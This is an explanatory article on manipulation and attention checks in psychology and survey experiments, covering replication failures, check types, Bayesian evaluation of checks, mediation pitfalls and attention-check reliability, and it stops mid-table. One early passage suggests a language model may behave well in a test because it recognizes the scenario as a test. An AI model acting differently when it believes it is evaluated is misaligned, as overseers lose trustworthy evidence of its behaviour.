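# Manipulation checks and attention checks in human experiments, and what they teach studies of language models

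## What manipulation checks and attention checks are

A manipulation check measures whether participants noticed, understood or felt what a study exposed them to. An attention check is a question, usually unrelated to the subject of the experiment, that tests whether a participant is reading at all. Psychologists, political scientists and survey researchers use both, largely because a result without them can be hard to interpret.

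A replication in relationship research is a good example. In 2002 the psychologist Eli Finkel and three colleagues reported that commitment to a romantic partner makes people respond less destructively to betrayal. They had students write answers to five prompts, either about their bond with their partner or about their independence. The students then read 12 imagined betrayals, such as a partner lying about something important, and rated how likely they were to react in various ways. Those who had written about the bond rated themselves less likely to retaliate or to give the partner the cold shoulder. Cheung, Campbell and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment in 16 laboratories with 2,284 participants for *Registered Replication Report*, and the effect almost disappeared. On a scale from 0 to 8, the two groups' ratings of retaliation differed by 0.06 points, compared with 0.65 in the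 original.

That number would count against the theory only if the writing task had changed participants' commitment. The laboratories had also asked participants how committed they felt. In the original study, the group that wrote about the bond scored 1.33 points higher on commitment, but in the replication the gap was 0.02. Because the task had not changed commitment, the replication did not test what such a change does, and Cheung and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence "for (or against)" the theory. Finkel, in a commentary quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Effect of Commitment on Forgiveness Investigated in Large-Scale Replication Project*, was surprised that the check had failed. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since participants had to write answers to the prompts. They more probably read the prompts and felt about as committed as before.

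The same doubt applies when a language model behaves well in a test scenario. The model might behave just as well in a real case, or it may have misunderstood the scenario or recognized it as a test.

### The parts of an experiment

Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether people support a war less when they expect the government to bring back the military draft. Suppose she recruits 200 people and randomly assigns 100 of them to read an article reporting that a draft is likely, while the other 100 read an article about something else. The article is the treatment, which is what she varies between groups. Everyone then rates their support for the war from 0 to 100. This rating is the outcome, which is what she wants to measure. The construct is the inner state or idea that she wants the treatment to change, so that she can see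 its effect on the outcome. Here it is the belief that a draft is coming, which she can't set directly.

In *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025) call random assignment "the great equalizer". It puts pacifists, veterans and careless readers in both groups in roughly equal shares, so with enough participants, a difference in the outcome most likely comes from the article.

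The simplest result she can report is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average outcome of everyone assigned to the draft article minus the average outcome of everyone assigned to the other one, with nobody dropped. Medical researchers analyze clinical trials the same way, keeping patients who did not follow the instructions in their randomly assigned groups.

Some invented numbers show what inattention does to this figure. Say the article lowers support by 10 points in anyone who takes it in and does nothing to anyone who skips it. If all 100 people in the treatment group read it, the expected intention-to-treat effect is −10. If 40 of them skip it, the expected effect is

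0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0 = −6.

Whether she would detect an effect of that size depends on how much people's ratings vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 3.5 points. An effect of 10 points would then be nearly three standard errors from zero, but an effect of 6 points would be fewer than two, so by the usual convention she would report no significant effect. A skipping rate of 40% is high but plausible, because according to Kane, estimates of inattention in survey experiments often fall between about 15% and 40%.

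A null result can have causes other than inattention. Participants might read the article but not believe it. They might have seen the same story in the news the week before, so that both groups already expect a draft. Or the article might convince them that a draft is coming without changing their view of the war. Only this last possibility counts against her hypothesis, but the intention-to-treat effect looks much the same in all of these cases.

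### Kinds of check, with sample items

The draft article works only if a participant reads, understands and believes it. Each kind of check tests a different step, so a participant can pass one and fail another.

The most direct way to measure the construct is to have participants rate the intended state. In the commitment replication, participants rated their agreement with seven statements from 0 to 8, including "I am committed to maintaining my relationship with my partner", and the laboratories averaged the answers. These ratings have no right answer, so no individual passes or fails. The experimenter compares group averages to see whether the treatment made them differ. Additional ratings can detect side effects. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a film that makes viewers sad, as intended, but also makes them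 hostile toward the experimenter for showing it. A second rating, of hostility, would detect this.

Ratings depend on what people are able and willing to report. Viewers of a film that is obviously meant to frighten may report fear they didn't feel, or may not want to admit fear they did feel. Another problem arises when the treatment is recalling an event, such as a time when one had no control. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out that participants may then rate how they felt during the event. High scores would show that they picked a suitable memory, but not whether they feel powerless now.

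A factual manipulation check has a right answer. *No Harm in Checking* (Kane and Barabas, 2019) uses the term for objective questions about key elements of the experiment. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from a study of referral bonuses for an email program. Some participants read a version in which they sent the invitations, others read one in which a friend did, and participants were asked which version they had read. A correct answer suggests that the person noticed the detail and still remembers it, though with only two options they may have guessed. It does not establish that the detail had any effect, since someone can accurately report that the article predicted a draft without believing it.

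Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced the instructional manipulation check, or IMC, in *Instructional manipulation checks*. It looks like an ordinary survey question about which sports the participant plays, with a list of sports to click and a button to continue. The block of text above the list contains an instruction to ignore the sports and the button and click on the title of the page instead. Anyone who clicks a sport or the button fails. Lundmark and colleagues show a variant that lists everyday activities such as cooking and napping, with a hidden instruction to tick only "Other" and write in the box "I have read the instructions".

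Oppenheimer and colleagues designed the IMC to catch satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best one. They first tried it on paper, where participants had to write "I read the instructions" somewhere on the page. Among 336 Stanford undergraduates who were considering a major or minor in psychology, 17.5% failed. The rate was 28.7% among 87 students with no such interest, and 14.0% among 57 similar students who filled in the forms under supervision. We would expect this pattern if failing reflects low effort. Despite its name, the IMC is an attention check and does not measure anything about the treatment. It helps an experimenter only if people who miss the hidden instruction also miss other instructions and give worse answers as a result. Oppenheimer and colleagues stated both assumptions and set out to test them.

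Some attention checks put their instruction in plain view. One item that Lundmark and colleagues reproduce asks participants to select "Slightly disagree" on a seven-point scale, supposedly to make sure that their computer is working properly. The instruction is a single line directly above the answers, so the item catches people who click without reading even one line. People who skim long paragraphs will usually pass it, even though the treatment is often in a long paragraph.

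Comprehension checks ask about the rules, incentives or situation. They matter most in experiments on choices with consequences. Wilson and colleagues describe a game in which each player privately decides whether to cooperate or defect. Everyone profits if all cooperate, but a lone defector earns far more. In one session, the only defector won $19 and the cooperators got $1 each. A suitable check would be "How much will you earn, compared with the others, if you alone defect?" A player who gets this wrong and then cooperates may look generous without having known that defecting would earn them more. For online studies, where no experimenter can clear up misunderstandings, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking such questions before the treatment and letting people continue only once they answer correctly.

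When an experiment relies on a cover story, the experimenter also needs a suspicion probe, which asks participants, normally at the end, whether they believed it. The commitment replication told participants that the writing task and the betrayal questions belonged to two separate studies. It ended with six open questions, which began by asking whether anything had seemed strange and narrowed to whether the two studies were related and whether everyone had received the same writing prompts. Wilson and colleagues recommend an interview that narrows in a similar way and ends by asking whether there was "more to the experiment than meets the eye". They admit that this last question is nearly a giveaway, and that many people say yes to avoid seeming gullible. Researchers therefore have to judge how close a participant's suspicion comes to the truth. Because this takes judgment, the replication's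 laboratories drew up two lists of exclusions. The list of clear-cut cases, which also covered other reasons for exclusion, such as being outside the age range, held 210 people. Adding judgment calls, such as participants who thought the studies might be related because both were about dating, raised the total to nearly 580.

Finally, an experimenter can ask participants whether to use their data. In the version in Lundmark and colleagues, participants read that researchers prefer to leave out people who did not pay close attention, and that they will receive full payment whatever they answer. They then answer the question, "Do you believe that your data should be included in analysis?" This can identify participants who know they were careless and are willing to admit it, but there may not be many of them. In a study by Oppenheimer and colleagues, people who failed the IMC rated their own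 motivation at 5.5 out of 9, compared with 5.6 for people who passed.

### Origins and use

The advice to check manipulations is about as old as writing on laboratory experiments in social psychology. In 1953, Leon Festinger called checking "a worthwhile precaution" and warned that experimenters can rarely assume in advance that a treatment will succeed or will match the concept they have in mind.

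Stanley Schachter used such a check for a second purpose in his experiments on anxiety, published in 1959. As Hauser and colleagues recount, a stern experimenter in a white lab coat told participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. Participants immediately filled out an anxiety scale, then indicated whether they would rather wait alone or with others. Schachter hypothesized that anxious people seek company. The threat raised anxiety in the first experiment but did not reliably do so in some of the follow-ups. Many people who had received the mild version reported more anxiety than some who had received the frightening one. So Schachter regrouped participants by the anxiety they reported, and a relationship that had not been significant between the assigned groups became significant.

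Schachter called this an internal analysis. It is suggestive, but Wilson and colleagues point out that it is no longer an experiment. People who become anxious easily may differ in other ways from people who do not, and one of those differences could explain why they want company. The commitment replication produced the same kind of evidence. Participants who reported more commitment also reported less inclination to retaliate (a correlation of −0.18), although the writing task had changed neither. Cheung and colleagues did not take this correlation as proof that commitment causes forgiveness. Dropping people who fail a check can also bias the result, because the groups then depend partly on how participants responded and not only on how they were assigned.

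Hauser and colleagues measured how common checks had become by reviewing all 614 empirical papers that five psychology journals published in 2015 and the first two months of 2016.

| Journal | Papers | With a manipulation check | With a verbal check in a fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Personality and Social Psychology (attitudes and social cognition section) | 35 | 22 (63%) | 19 (54%) |
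| Journal of Experimental Social Psychology | 135 | 71 (53%) | 69 (51%) |
| Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin | 140 | 58 (41%) | 52 (37%) |
| Journal of Experimental Psychology: General | 110 | 24 (22%) | 19 (17%) |
| Psychological Science | 194 | 29 (15%) | 21 (11%) |
| All five | 614 | 204 (33%) | 180 (29%) |

Of the 204 papers with a check, 180 (88%) presented it in words and always at the same point in the procedure. Researchers who never vary a question's position cannot tell from their own data whether that position affected later answers.

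These percentages probably overstate how often researchers check any particular treatment, because a paper with several experiments counts even if only one of them has a check. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* reports figures from Chester and Lasko, who counted treatments instead. They found 348 treatments in 49 articles from the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, about seven per article, and only a third had a manipulation check. For 48%, the researchers offered no check, pilot test or citation to show that the treatment worked. In political science, according to Kane, well under half of published experiments have a manipulation check.

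Attention checks became popular as psychologists moved their experiments from the laboratory to the internet. By 2019, according to Lundmark and colleagues, 42% of the 139 articles in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology used them to exclude participants.

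## Whether an experiment needs a manipulation check

Suppose the researcher with the article about a draft also asks all participants, as a manipulation check, how likely they think a draft is, from 0 to 100. What she can conclude depends on whether the two groups differ in their answers and whether they differ in their support for the war.

### The four possible results

| | Support for the war differs | Support for the war does not differ |
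|---|---|---|
| Expectation of a draft differs | The article changed support. The expectation may be the reason, but so may anything else the article changed. | The article changed the expectation but not support. This counts against the hypothesis. |
| Expectation of a draft does not differ | The article changed support, either by some other route or through a change in expectation that the question missed. | The article probably didn't change the expectation, so the experiment barely tests the hypothesis. |

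Even if both differ, expecting a draft may not be what turned people against the war. Trafimow (2020), in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*, explains why with an imaginary experiment. Pilots who do a task meant to make them more alert perform better in a flight simulator than pilots who don't. A journal editor rejects the paper because the task may have made the pilots more motivated instead, and suggests that measuring alertness would have helped. But if the task raised both alertness and motivation, and only motivation improved their flying, the pilots would still have scored higher on alertness.

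Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, use Bayes' rule to describe what makes evidence valuable:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

A successful check may add little evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose support for the war fell, and the researcher considers two causes equally likely. Either participants expected a draft, or they got the impression that the war was going badly, since a government that needs a draft is presumably short of soldiers. If the expectation was the cause, the check might have a 95% chance of succeeding. If the impression was the cause, the chance might still be 85%, because the article reports that a draft is likely. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 1.12, so a successful check raises the probability that the expectation was the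 cause from 50% to only 53%.

A failed check would be more informative. Its probability is 5% if the expectation caused the effect and 15% if the impression did, so it would lower the probability of her preferred explanation from 50% to 25%. She should change her mind less if her question often misses real changes, because failed checks would then be common under both explanations. In either case, the effect on support remains, and random assignment still makes the article its most likely cause.

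When support does not change, a check is worth much more. Suppose she starts out giving her hypothesis a probability of 50%, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the article will change people's expectations. If it does and the hypothesis is true, she has an 80% chance of detecting an effect on support. Otherwise she has a 5% chance of finding one by accident. Her check detects a real change in expectations 90% of the time and falsely indicates one 10% of the time. The probability of a successful check together with no detected effect on support is then

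0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.146 if the hypothesis is true, and

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) × 0.95 = 0.551 if it is false.

After this result, the probability of her hypothesis is 0.146 / (0.146 + 0.551), or 21%. The same calculation with a failed check gives 47%, almost the probability she started with. The commitment replication was in roughly this position. With no check, she would get 34% and wouldn't know whether the article had failed or the hypothesis was wrong.

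The size of the change also matters. If the article raised the average expectation from 40 to 43, a large enough sample would make the check statistically significant, but few people would have changed their minds by much. Unchanged support would then be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024) gives the same reason for using checks. It is a meta-analysis of experiments that tried to make people think more or less carefully about moral dilemmas. Of its 109 effect sizes, 58 came from studies with a check, and 56 of those checks succeeded. In the studies with successful checks, the treatments changed moral judgments by an average of only 0.11 standard deviations. Because the checks succeeded, failed treatments are less likely to explain this small effect. But the most common check compared how long people took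 to answer, and people can be slow without thinking carefully.

### The case against routine checks

In 1998, the social psychologists Harold Sigall and Judson Mills argued that experiments do not need manipulation checks. *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) restates their argument. If a treatment has the predicted effect and nobody can think of another explanation, a successful check adds nothing, and a failed check does not undo the effect. If there are other explanations, a successful check does not rule them out, and a failed check does not establish that one of them is right. Sigall and Mills made an exception for treatments that have no effect on the outcome, where a successful check could suggest that the hypothesis was wrong, but they thought researchers could get the same information from a second outcome measure.

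Fayant and colleagues doubt that this exception is worth much, because a check can measure something closely related to the construct instead of the construct itself. Someone who has just read an article saying that a draft is likely might repeat this when asked, without expecting a draft. The check would succeed even though the article had not changed their belief.

They also think checks have drawbacks. Answering one may change how people behave afterwards. A check also gives the experiment a second statistical test to pass if reviewers want to see an effect on both the check and the outcome. Suppose the treatment changes both the construct and the outcome, and the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting each change. If the two detections are independent, the chance of detecting both is 64%.

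Their main worry is that a successful check creates false confidence. The researcher may stop looking for other explanations and see no need to repeat the experiment with a different treatment. She could have used a radio announcement or a sample call-up letter instead of an article, each with its own side effects. If all three lowered support for the war, that would be more convincing evidence than any single check that the expectation they all create is the cause.

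To find out whether researchers had accepted the 1998 argument, Fayant and colleagues surveyed 101 people at a social psychology conference in Geneva in 2016. Respondents acted as reviewers and read a summary of an experiment. In it, a speaker who claimed to be fully committed to student activities persuaded students more than one who claimed to be only slightly committed. The experimenters attributed this to the committed speaker being more likeable, but that speaker might also have seemed to have higher status. Half of the respondents read that a check had confirmed the difference in likeability, and the others read nothing about a check.

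| | No check mentioned | Successful check mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that likeability caused the effect (1 to 10) | 4.53 | 5.12 |
| A check allows this conclusion | 71% | 40% |
| A well-designed laboratory experiment needs a check | 80% | 77% |
| Would accept the paper for a conference | 86% | 81% |

Averaged over the two groups, 78% of respondents considered a check necessary, compared with 60% in Sigall and Mills's own survey. The evidence for false confidence is weaker. The difference in certainty was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and respondents were more impressed by a hypothetical check than by a real one. The missing check also did not make them less willing to accept the paper, though journal reviewers might be stricter.

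The argument of Sigall and Mills is strongest once we know that the treatment had an effect, but a researcher has to decide whether to include a check before she knows this. Trafimow takes this into account, advising that the more confident she is that the outcome will change, the less she needs a check. But researchers are often wrong about whether the outcome will change, and someone who was sure of the result would have little reason to run the experiment.

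### The case for better checks

Fiedler and colleagues argue that a hypothesis predicts an effect only if the manipulation changes what it is meant to change. If expecting a draft lowers support for the war, the researcher can predict a fall in support only if her article makes people expect a draft. An experiment that does not establish this has not met the condition for its prediction. Fiedler and colleagues doubt whether psychology can be called scientific if it ignores manipulation checks.

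But they agree with the critics that an ordinary successful check leaves other explanations open. One of their examples is research in which thinking about death makes people more politically conservative. A check could confirm that participants were thinking about death, but the cause might still be a more general feeling of incompleteness. Researchers could also produce that feeling by interrupting a task or reminding students how far they are from graduating.

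Their solution is a "diagnostic check", which measures the most plausible rival constructs as well as the intended one. The researcher with the draft article could ask participants how well they think the war is going. Suppose the two groups give the same answers. This result might have a probability of 90% if the expectation of a draft lowered support, and 20% if the impression that the war was going badly lowered it, since the question sometimes misses a real difference. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so the probability that the expectation of a draft was the cause rises from 50% to 82%.

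This only works if the question about the war is good at detecting differences. Trafimow points out that a measure may fail to change because it is a bad measure. If the question missed real differences 70% of the time, the same result would raise the probability only to 56%. A researcher can test the question by checking that the answers change after something that ought to change them, such as a report of a lost battle, but this takes another study.

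The disagreement is partly about terminology. Trafimow calls a measure of motivation in the pilot experiment a test of a competing explanation, not a manipulation check, and accepts that such a test can be worth including. Fayant and colleagues object that nobody can think of every alternative explanation, let alone measure it. Fiedler and colleagues concede this, and ask researchers to deal with the alternatives that matter for the theory.

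They also want researchers to stop asking participants whether they felt the intended state, because the question gives away what the experiment is about. In one study they praise, researchers paired faces with descriptions of good or bad behavior. Participants later liked the faces paired with good behavior more, even when they saw a face for only 35 milliseconds and did not consciously recognize it. As a check, the researchers had participants judge the faces with unlimited time, and found that the pairings had made the faces more or less likeable. In a creativity experiment, Fiedler's laboratory tried to make some people focus on achieving gains and others on avoiding losses. It checked whether this had worked by looking at which kind of words participants found in a crossword puzzle.

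Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, is more critical of manipulation checks. A good treatment changes the intended construct and nothing else, but a successful check is evidence only that the construct changed. The leap in the title is to infer from this that the construct caused the effect. Gruijters considers checks "at best uninformative" for explaining effects, and thinks they more likely weaken the test of a hypothesis. Gruijters instead recommends investigating what else a treatment changes, making predictions that would probably fail if the theory were wrong, trying to cast doubt on competing explanations, and comparing explanations on their merits. Much of this is close to what Fiedler and colleagues want from a diagnostic check. "Uninformative" is too strong a description of all checks, since the failed check in the commitment replication greatly changed what the null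 result meant.

### The quality of checks in use

The checks that researchers run rarely meet the standard that Fiedler and colleagues set. They examined 175 studies published in 2018 in the attitudes and social cognition section of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Of these, 143 were experiments, and 71 of the experiments (50%) had a check. Researchers also tried to rule out effects on rival constructs in only nine experiments (6%). Many of the other checks tested only whether participants had paid attention or remembered the instructions, or made it obvious which answer the researchers wanted. The coders agreed 87% of the time on whether a study had a check, but Fiedler and colleagues admit that grading quality was more subjective. Three of the four coders also wrote the paper, which favors a demanding standard.

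Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, reached a similar conclusion from the 348 treatments they found in the same journal's 2017 issues. Researchers had invented the vast majority of these treatments for the study at hand, without validating them first. They had pilot-tested only a minority. Most manipulation checks were a single question on which participants rated their own state, and only a few met Chester and Lasko's criteria for real validation.

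*An untested foundation?*, from the news site of Chester and Lasko's university, VCU, reports that about 42% of the treatments had no evidence of validity. This matches the "roughly two fifths" in their abstract, so the 48% that *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* attributes to them is probably too high. Chester stressed that a lack of evidence does not make these treatments invalid, and that "their validity is just unknown".

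The answer to a single question contains a lot of random error, so a manipulation check that relies on one question can fail even when the treatment worked. Ejelöv and Luke reviewed manipulation checks in experimental social psychology in 2020 and found that researchers rarely analyzed them except to exclude data.

### Using the check as a mediator

Some researchers also treat a check as a mediator, a step between the treatment and the outcome. They reason that if the article changed support for the war by making people expect a draft, people's answers to the check should account for the article's effect. The usual analysis estimates the effect of the article on the check and the relationship between the check and support for the war among people who read the same article, then multiplies the two estimates.

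Suppose the article raises the expectation of a draft by 20 points and, within each group, people who score one point higher on that expectation support the war 0.3 points less. The estimated indirect effect is 20 × (−0.3) = −6 points. If the article lowered support by 6 points in total, the expectation seems to explain the whole drop.

But the researcher randomized only the articles, not how strongly people within each group expected a draft. People who distrust the government may be more likely both to expect a draft and to oppose the war. The −0.3 could come entirely from this distrust, in which case raising someone's expectation would not change their support. As Hauser and colleagues point out, this makes the evidence correlational, just as it was when Schachter regrouped his participants by how anxious they felt. Trafimow showed how misleading a mediation analysis can be by running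 one on data about planets. It strongly supported the hypothesis that a planet's velocity causes its mass, which in turn causes its momentum and kinetic energy.

Random error in the check also distorts the estimate of the indirect effect. Suppose the −0.3 is a real effect of the expectation, but half of the variation in answers within each group is random error. Because this error is unrelated to support for the war, it shrinks the slope the researcher finds to about −0.15. Her estimate of the indirect effect then falls to 20 × (−0.15) = −3, and the other 3 points will wrongly look like an effect that bypassed the expectation. Hauser and colleagues warn that in an analysis with several predictors, measurement error can even reverse the sign of a relationship.

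Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, found that a very effective treatment and an accurate check create a new problem, because they make an indirect effect hard to detect. For each combination of settings, they simulated 1,000 experiments with 100 participants each, and the construct was always related to the outcome. In some of these simulations, the treatment gave everyone in a group exactly the same level of the construct, and the check correlated 0.95 with the construct. When the construct and the check both had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the analysis detected an indirect effect in only 8.8% of simulations. When both correlations were 0.5, it detected one in 16.3%.

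This happened because the check and the group had become almost interchangeable. If everyone who read the draft article expects a draft and nobody else does, the answers to the check add almost no information beyond which article each person read. The analysis then has to separate the contributions of the check and the group using the small differences that remain within each group, which in this case are pure error.

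Some of Han and Lee's simulations produced large indirect effects with the wrong sign, but these are less worrying than they look. In one, the construct had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and the check had a correlation of only 0.3. With a check this accurate, that can happen only if the check's error has a correlation of about −0.56 with the outcome, which ordinary random error would not have. The analysis worked better when the treatment was weaker and people within each group still differed in the construct, but those differences might have other causes, such as distrust of the government.

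*On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* recommends instrumental variables analysis. The simplest form compares only the randomly assigned groups and divides the article's effect on support by its effect on the expectation, which gives −6 / 20 = −0.3 points of support per point of expectation. Random error in individual answers does not bias this estimate in the same way, because it tends to cancel out in the group averages. But the calculation assumes that the article affected support only through the expectation, and a successful check can't establish that either.

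Another experiment can test more directly whether the expectation matters. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a causal chain*, argue that separate experiments on each link are often better than a mediation analysis. One experiment tests whether the treatment changes the construct, and another changes the construct directly and measures the outcome. Trafimow suggests a variation that holds the construct fixed. For example, a researcher could tell everyone that a new law forbids a draft and then have them read an article about how the government had considered one. If the article still lowered support, the expectation could not be the whole reason. But a treatment that changes or fixes the expectation may also change other things. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) warns that even experiments cannot overcome some obstacles to learning about mediators.

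### When each side is right

Whether the critics are right depends first on what the researcher wants to know. Schabram, Myers and Hardin (2024), in *Manipulation in Organizational Research*, compare two experiments that could use the same materials. In both, some participants read that an algorithm decided whom to lay off, and others read that a person did. In the first, the researchers want to know whether people find an algorithm's decisions less fair, so they can compare the two groups' fairness ratings. They varied the thing they are studying, so they don't need to show that it changed some further psychological state, although they may still want to check that participants noticed who made the decision.

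If the question is whether a feeling of unfairness makes employees less committed to their employer, the algorithm is only a means of producing that feeling, and the researchers need evidence that it did so. Schabram and colleagues recommend using the measured feeling as the cause in the analysis, though they accept that this gives up the causal conclusion random assignment would have supported. They reviewed 450 treatments published in five leading management journals over one year and found that most researchers who were interested in a state analyzed their experiments as if they were interested in the stimulus.

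The critics are also right that when an experiment produces the predicted effect and its only check is a rating of the intended state, the check does little to show that this state caused the effect. It would help more to measure the most serious rival cause, or to produce the same effect with a quite different treatment.

Fiedler and colleagues have the stronger argument when a null result is a real possibility, as with a new treatment or a replication. The check doesn't always have to be in the main experiment, since a pilot study on similar people can provide much of the same information. Even Fiedler and colleagues say that researchers can omit the check once earlier work has shown that a treatment works, as long as they repeat it from time to time.

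A manipulation that worked in an earlier study may not work in a later one. The writing task in the commitment study passed its check in 2002 but failed it in the replication.

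## How reliably attention checks detect inattention

Careful readers sometimes fail an attention check, and careless readers sometimes pass. How reliably a result indicates whether someone was paying attention depends on how often each error happens and on the proportion of careless people in the sample.

Suppose the researcher with the article about a draft recruits 1,000 people online, 700 of whom are attentive. Attentive people pass her check 90% of the time, and inattentive people 20% of the time.

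| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Inattentive | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Dropping everyone who fails the check would leave 690 people and raise the share of attentive people in the researcher's sample from 70% to 91%. But it would also remove 70 people who were reading carefully, or 23% of the 310 who fail.

The same check does worse in a more careful sample. If 950 people were attentive and 50 were not, 95 of the attentive people and 40 of the inattentive ones would fail, so about 70% of those flagged as careless would have been paying attention.

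Inattentive people can pass an attention check by luck. Someone who clicks at random on a seven-point scale has a one-in-seven chance of passing a check that asks for "Slightly disagree", and someone who ticks "Strongly disagree" for every item will always pass a check that asks for that answer. *More than just noise*, a 2026 paper on careless answers to questionnaires, lists lucky passes among the main weaknesses of relying on a single item.

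The 90% and 20% are invented. Real error rates are hard to measure because researchers rarely have an independent record of who was reading. In the experiments by Oppenheimer and colleagues, 14% of the supervised students failed the IMC. If all of those students were reading carefully, this would be the rate at which the IMC flags attentive people, but supervision can't guarantee that they were.

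### How well checks agree

Researchers often compare checks with each other instead. If two checks both detect inattention, people who fail one should tend to fail the other. Suppose the researcher uses two checks with the error rates above, and the errors are independent, so that an attentive person who slips up on one is no more likely to slip up on the other. The correlation between passing one and passing the other is then

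(share attentive × share inattentive × (difference in pass rates)²) ÷ (share passing × share failing)

= (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7²) ÷ (0.69 × 0.31) ≈ 0.48.

So even two fairly good checks will correlate only moderately. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, gave people several screeners, which are attention checks much like the IMC, and found that passing one correlated with passing another at 0.38 to 0.46. If inattentive people passed the invented checks 30% of the time instead of 20%, the checks would correlate at 0.38, and 88% of the people who passed one would still be attentive.

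Such a correlation could also have other causes. People who read poorly or dislike trick questions might fail several screeners for reasons unrelated to attention, which would raise the correlation without making the screeners better at detecting carelessness.

Using several items reduces the influence of luck. The standard measure of this is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people and not from random error. For the average of k items that correlate with each other at r, the reliability is

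kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single item has a reliability of 0.42, two items together have 0.59 and four have 0.74. Going from four to eight adds only 0.11. Berinsky and colleagues report in *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys* (2021) that a set of four works well, with two items in grids of statements and two multiple-choice questions.

Using several checks also lets a researcher do more than sort people into passes and fails. Here is what she would learn from four checks in the invented example, again assuming independent errors.

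| Checks passed | Share of the sample | Share of these people who are attentive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 21% | 96% |
| 2 | 8% | 42% |
| 1 | 13% | 2% |
| 0 | 12% | Under 0.1% |

If a researcher using four attention checks kept only people who passed all four, she would lose 34% of the attentive participants. If she also accepted people who passed three, she would lose 5% of the attentive participants and keep only 3% of the inattentive ones. In practice, accepting three passes helps less, because confusing wording or poor eyesight can make an attentive person fail several checks.

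Checks of different kinds agree less than screeners do. In a working analysis, *Within-Subjects Attention Check Study*, 543 students at an American university took five checks at the end of an hour-long session. One was an IMC, which 17.3% failed. Another, which 19.5% failed, said that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small" and asked students to type what was too small. The 94 students who failed the IMC did no worse on the trophy question than students who passed the IMC, though they should have if both items detected the same careless students. Of those 94, 15 (16%) got the trophy question wrong, compared with 20% of the students who passed the IMC.

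The analysis also tested whether distracted students fail the checks more often. Half of the students did harder versions of some tasks, such as holding a nine-letter string in memory instead of a two-letter one. Failures rose from 15.7% to 19.1% on the IMC and from 17.8% to 21.4% on the trophy question. With groups this size, both differences could easily be due to chance.

Experimenters most need to know how well an attention check tracks whether people read the treatment. Kane and Barabas found that passing an IMC was only weakly related to passing a factual manipulation check, and concluded that the two identify different sets of attentive people. Someone may read the IMC closely and then skim the article about a draft, or the other way round. Guessing and forgetting on the factual check must also weaken the relationship.

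*Evaluating the Construct Validity of Instructional Manipulation Checks* (2024) found much the same in two samples totaling 762 people. Failing an IMC only weakly predicted failure to recognize what the study was about. The IMC also agreed poorly with other measures of carelessness and added nothing to them. The paper advises against using it to screen participants.

Questions about the treatment itself, which Kane and Barabas recommend, are a much better guide to whether inattention caused a null result than an instructional manipulation check earlier in the survey.

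### Wandering attention and badly written questions

Accurate checks can still agree poorly, because attention comes and goes. Even two perfect checks would disagree about a person who was reading during one and not during the other. In the example with two checks, suppose that attentiveness during one check correlates at 0.8 with attentiveness during the other. The expected correlation between the checks then falls from 0.48 to 0.38, with no change in the accuracy of either.

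In *Careless responding detection revisited*, an experiment from 2024, groups answered a questionnaire carefully, partly carelessly or fully carelessly. The questionnaire included three bogus items, which are statements with an obvious answer. In the partly careless group, these items had a reliability of only 0.09, so people who missed one were hardly more likely to miss another. This hints that they read some items and skipped others. The careful group's reliability was also low, at 0.28, but nearly all careful people answer such items correctly, which leaves few differences to measure.

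People can read every word of an attention check and still fail it because the question is badly written. Researchers can separate these failures from inattention by randomly assigning people to different versions of the check at the same point in a survey. A difference in pass rates then most likely comes from the question.

The polling company YouGov varied both the timing and the layout of an attention check. The check asked people how interested they were in politics, after telling them to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested". Some people saw it about 30 seconds into a survey of roughly eight minutes, and others saw it after about five and a half minutes. The later check had a pass rate about 7 percentage points higher, although YouGov had expected people to tire and do worse. People may have settled into the survey by then, or some of the careless ones may already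 have quit.

Removing a line break between the instruction and the question also raised the pass rate by about 7 points, mainly among people with small screens, who may have had to scroll to see the whole text. YouGov had not planned the screen-size analysis and couldn't randomize screen size, but 61% of respondents took the survey on a mobile device, so the problem could affect many surveys.

Contradictory wording reduces a check's reliability more. *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*, a 2023 conference presentation by Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, compared checks in a German panel of 2,900 people and a Swedish panel of 3,800. One item told people to answer "Strongly disagree" whatever their true opinion, then asked how far they agreed with the statement "I am an attentive person". Another asked which news sites they used and also told them to tick two particular sites. The Swedish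 panel also tested versions of both items without the contradiction.

| Check | Passed in Germany | Passed in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| "Strongly disagree", contradictory wording | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| "Strongly disagree", contradiction removed | – | 93.7% |
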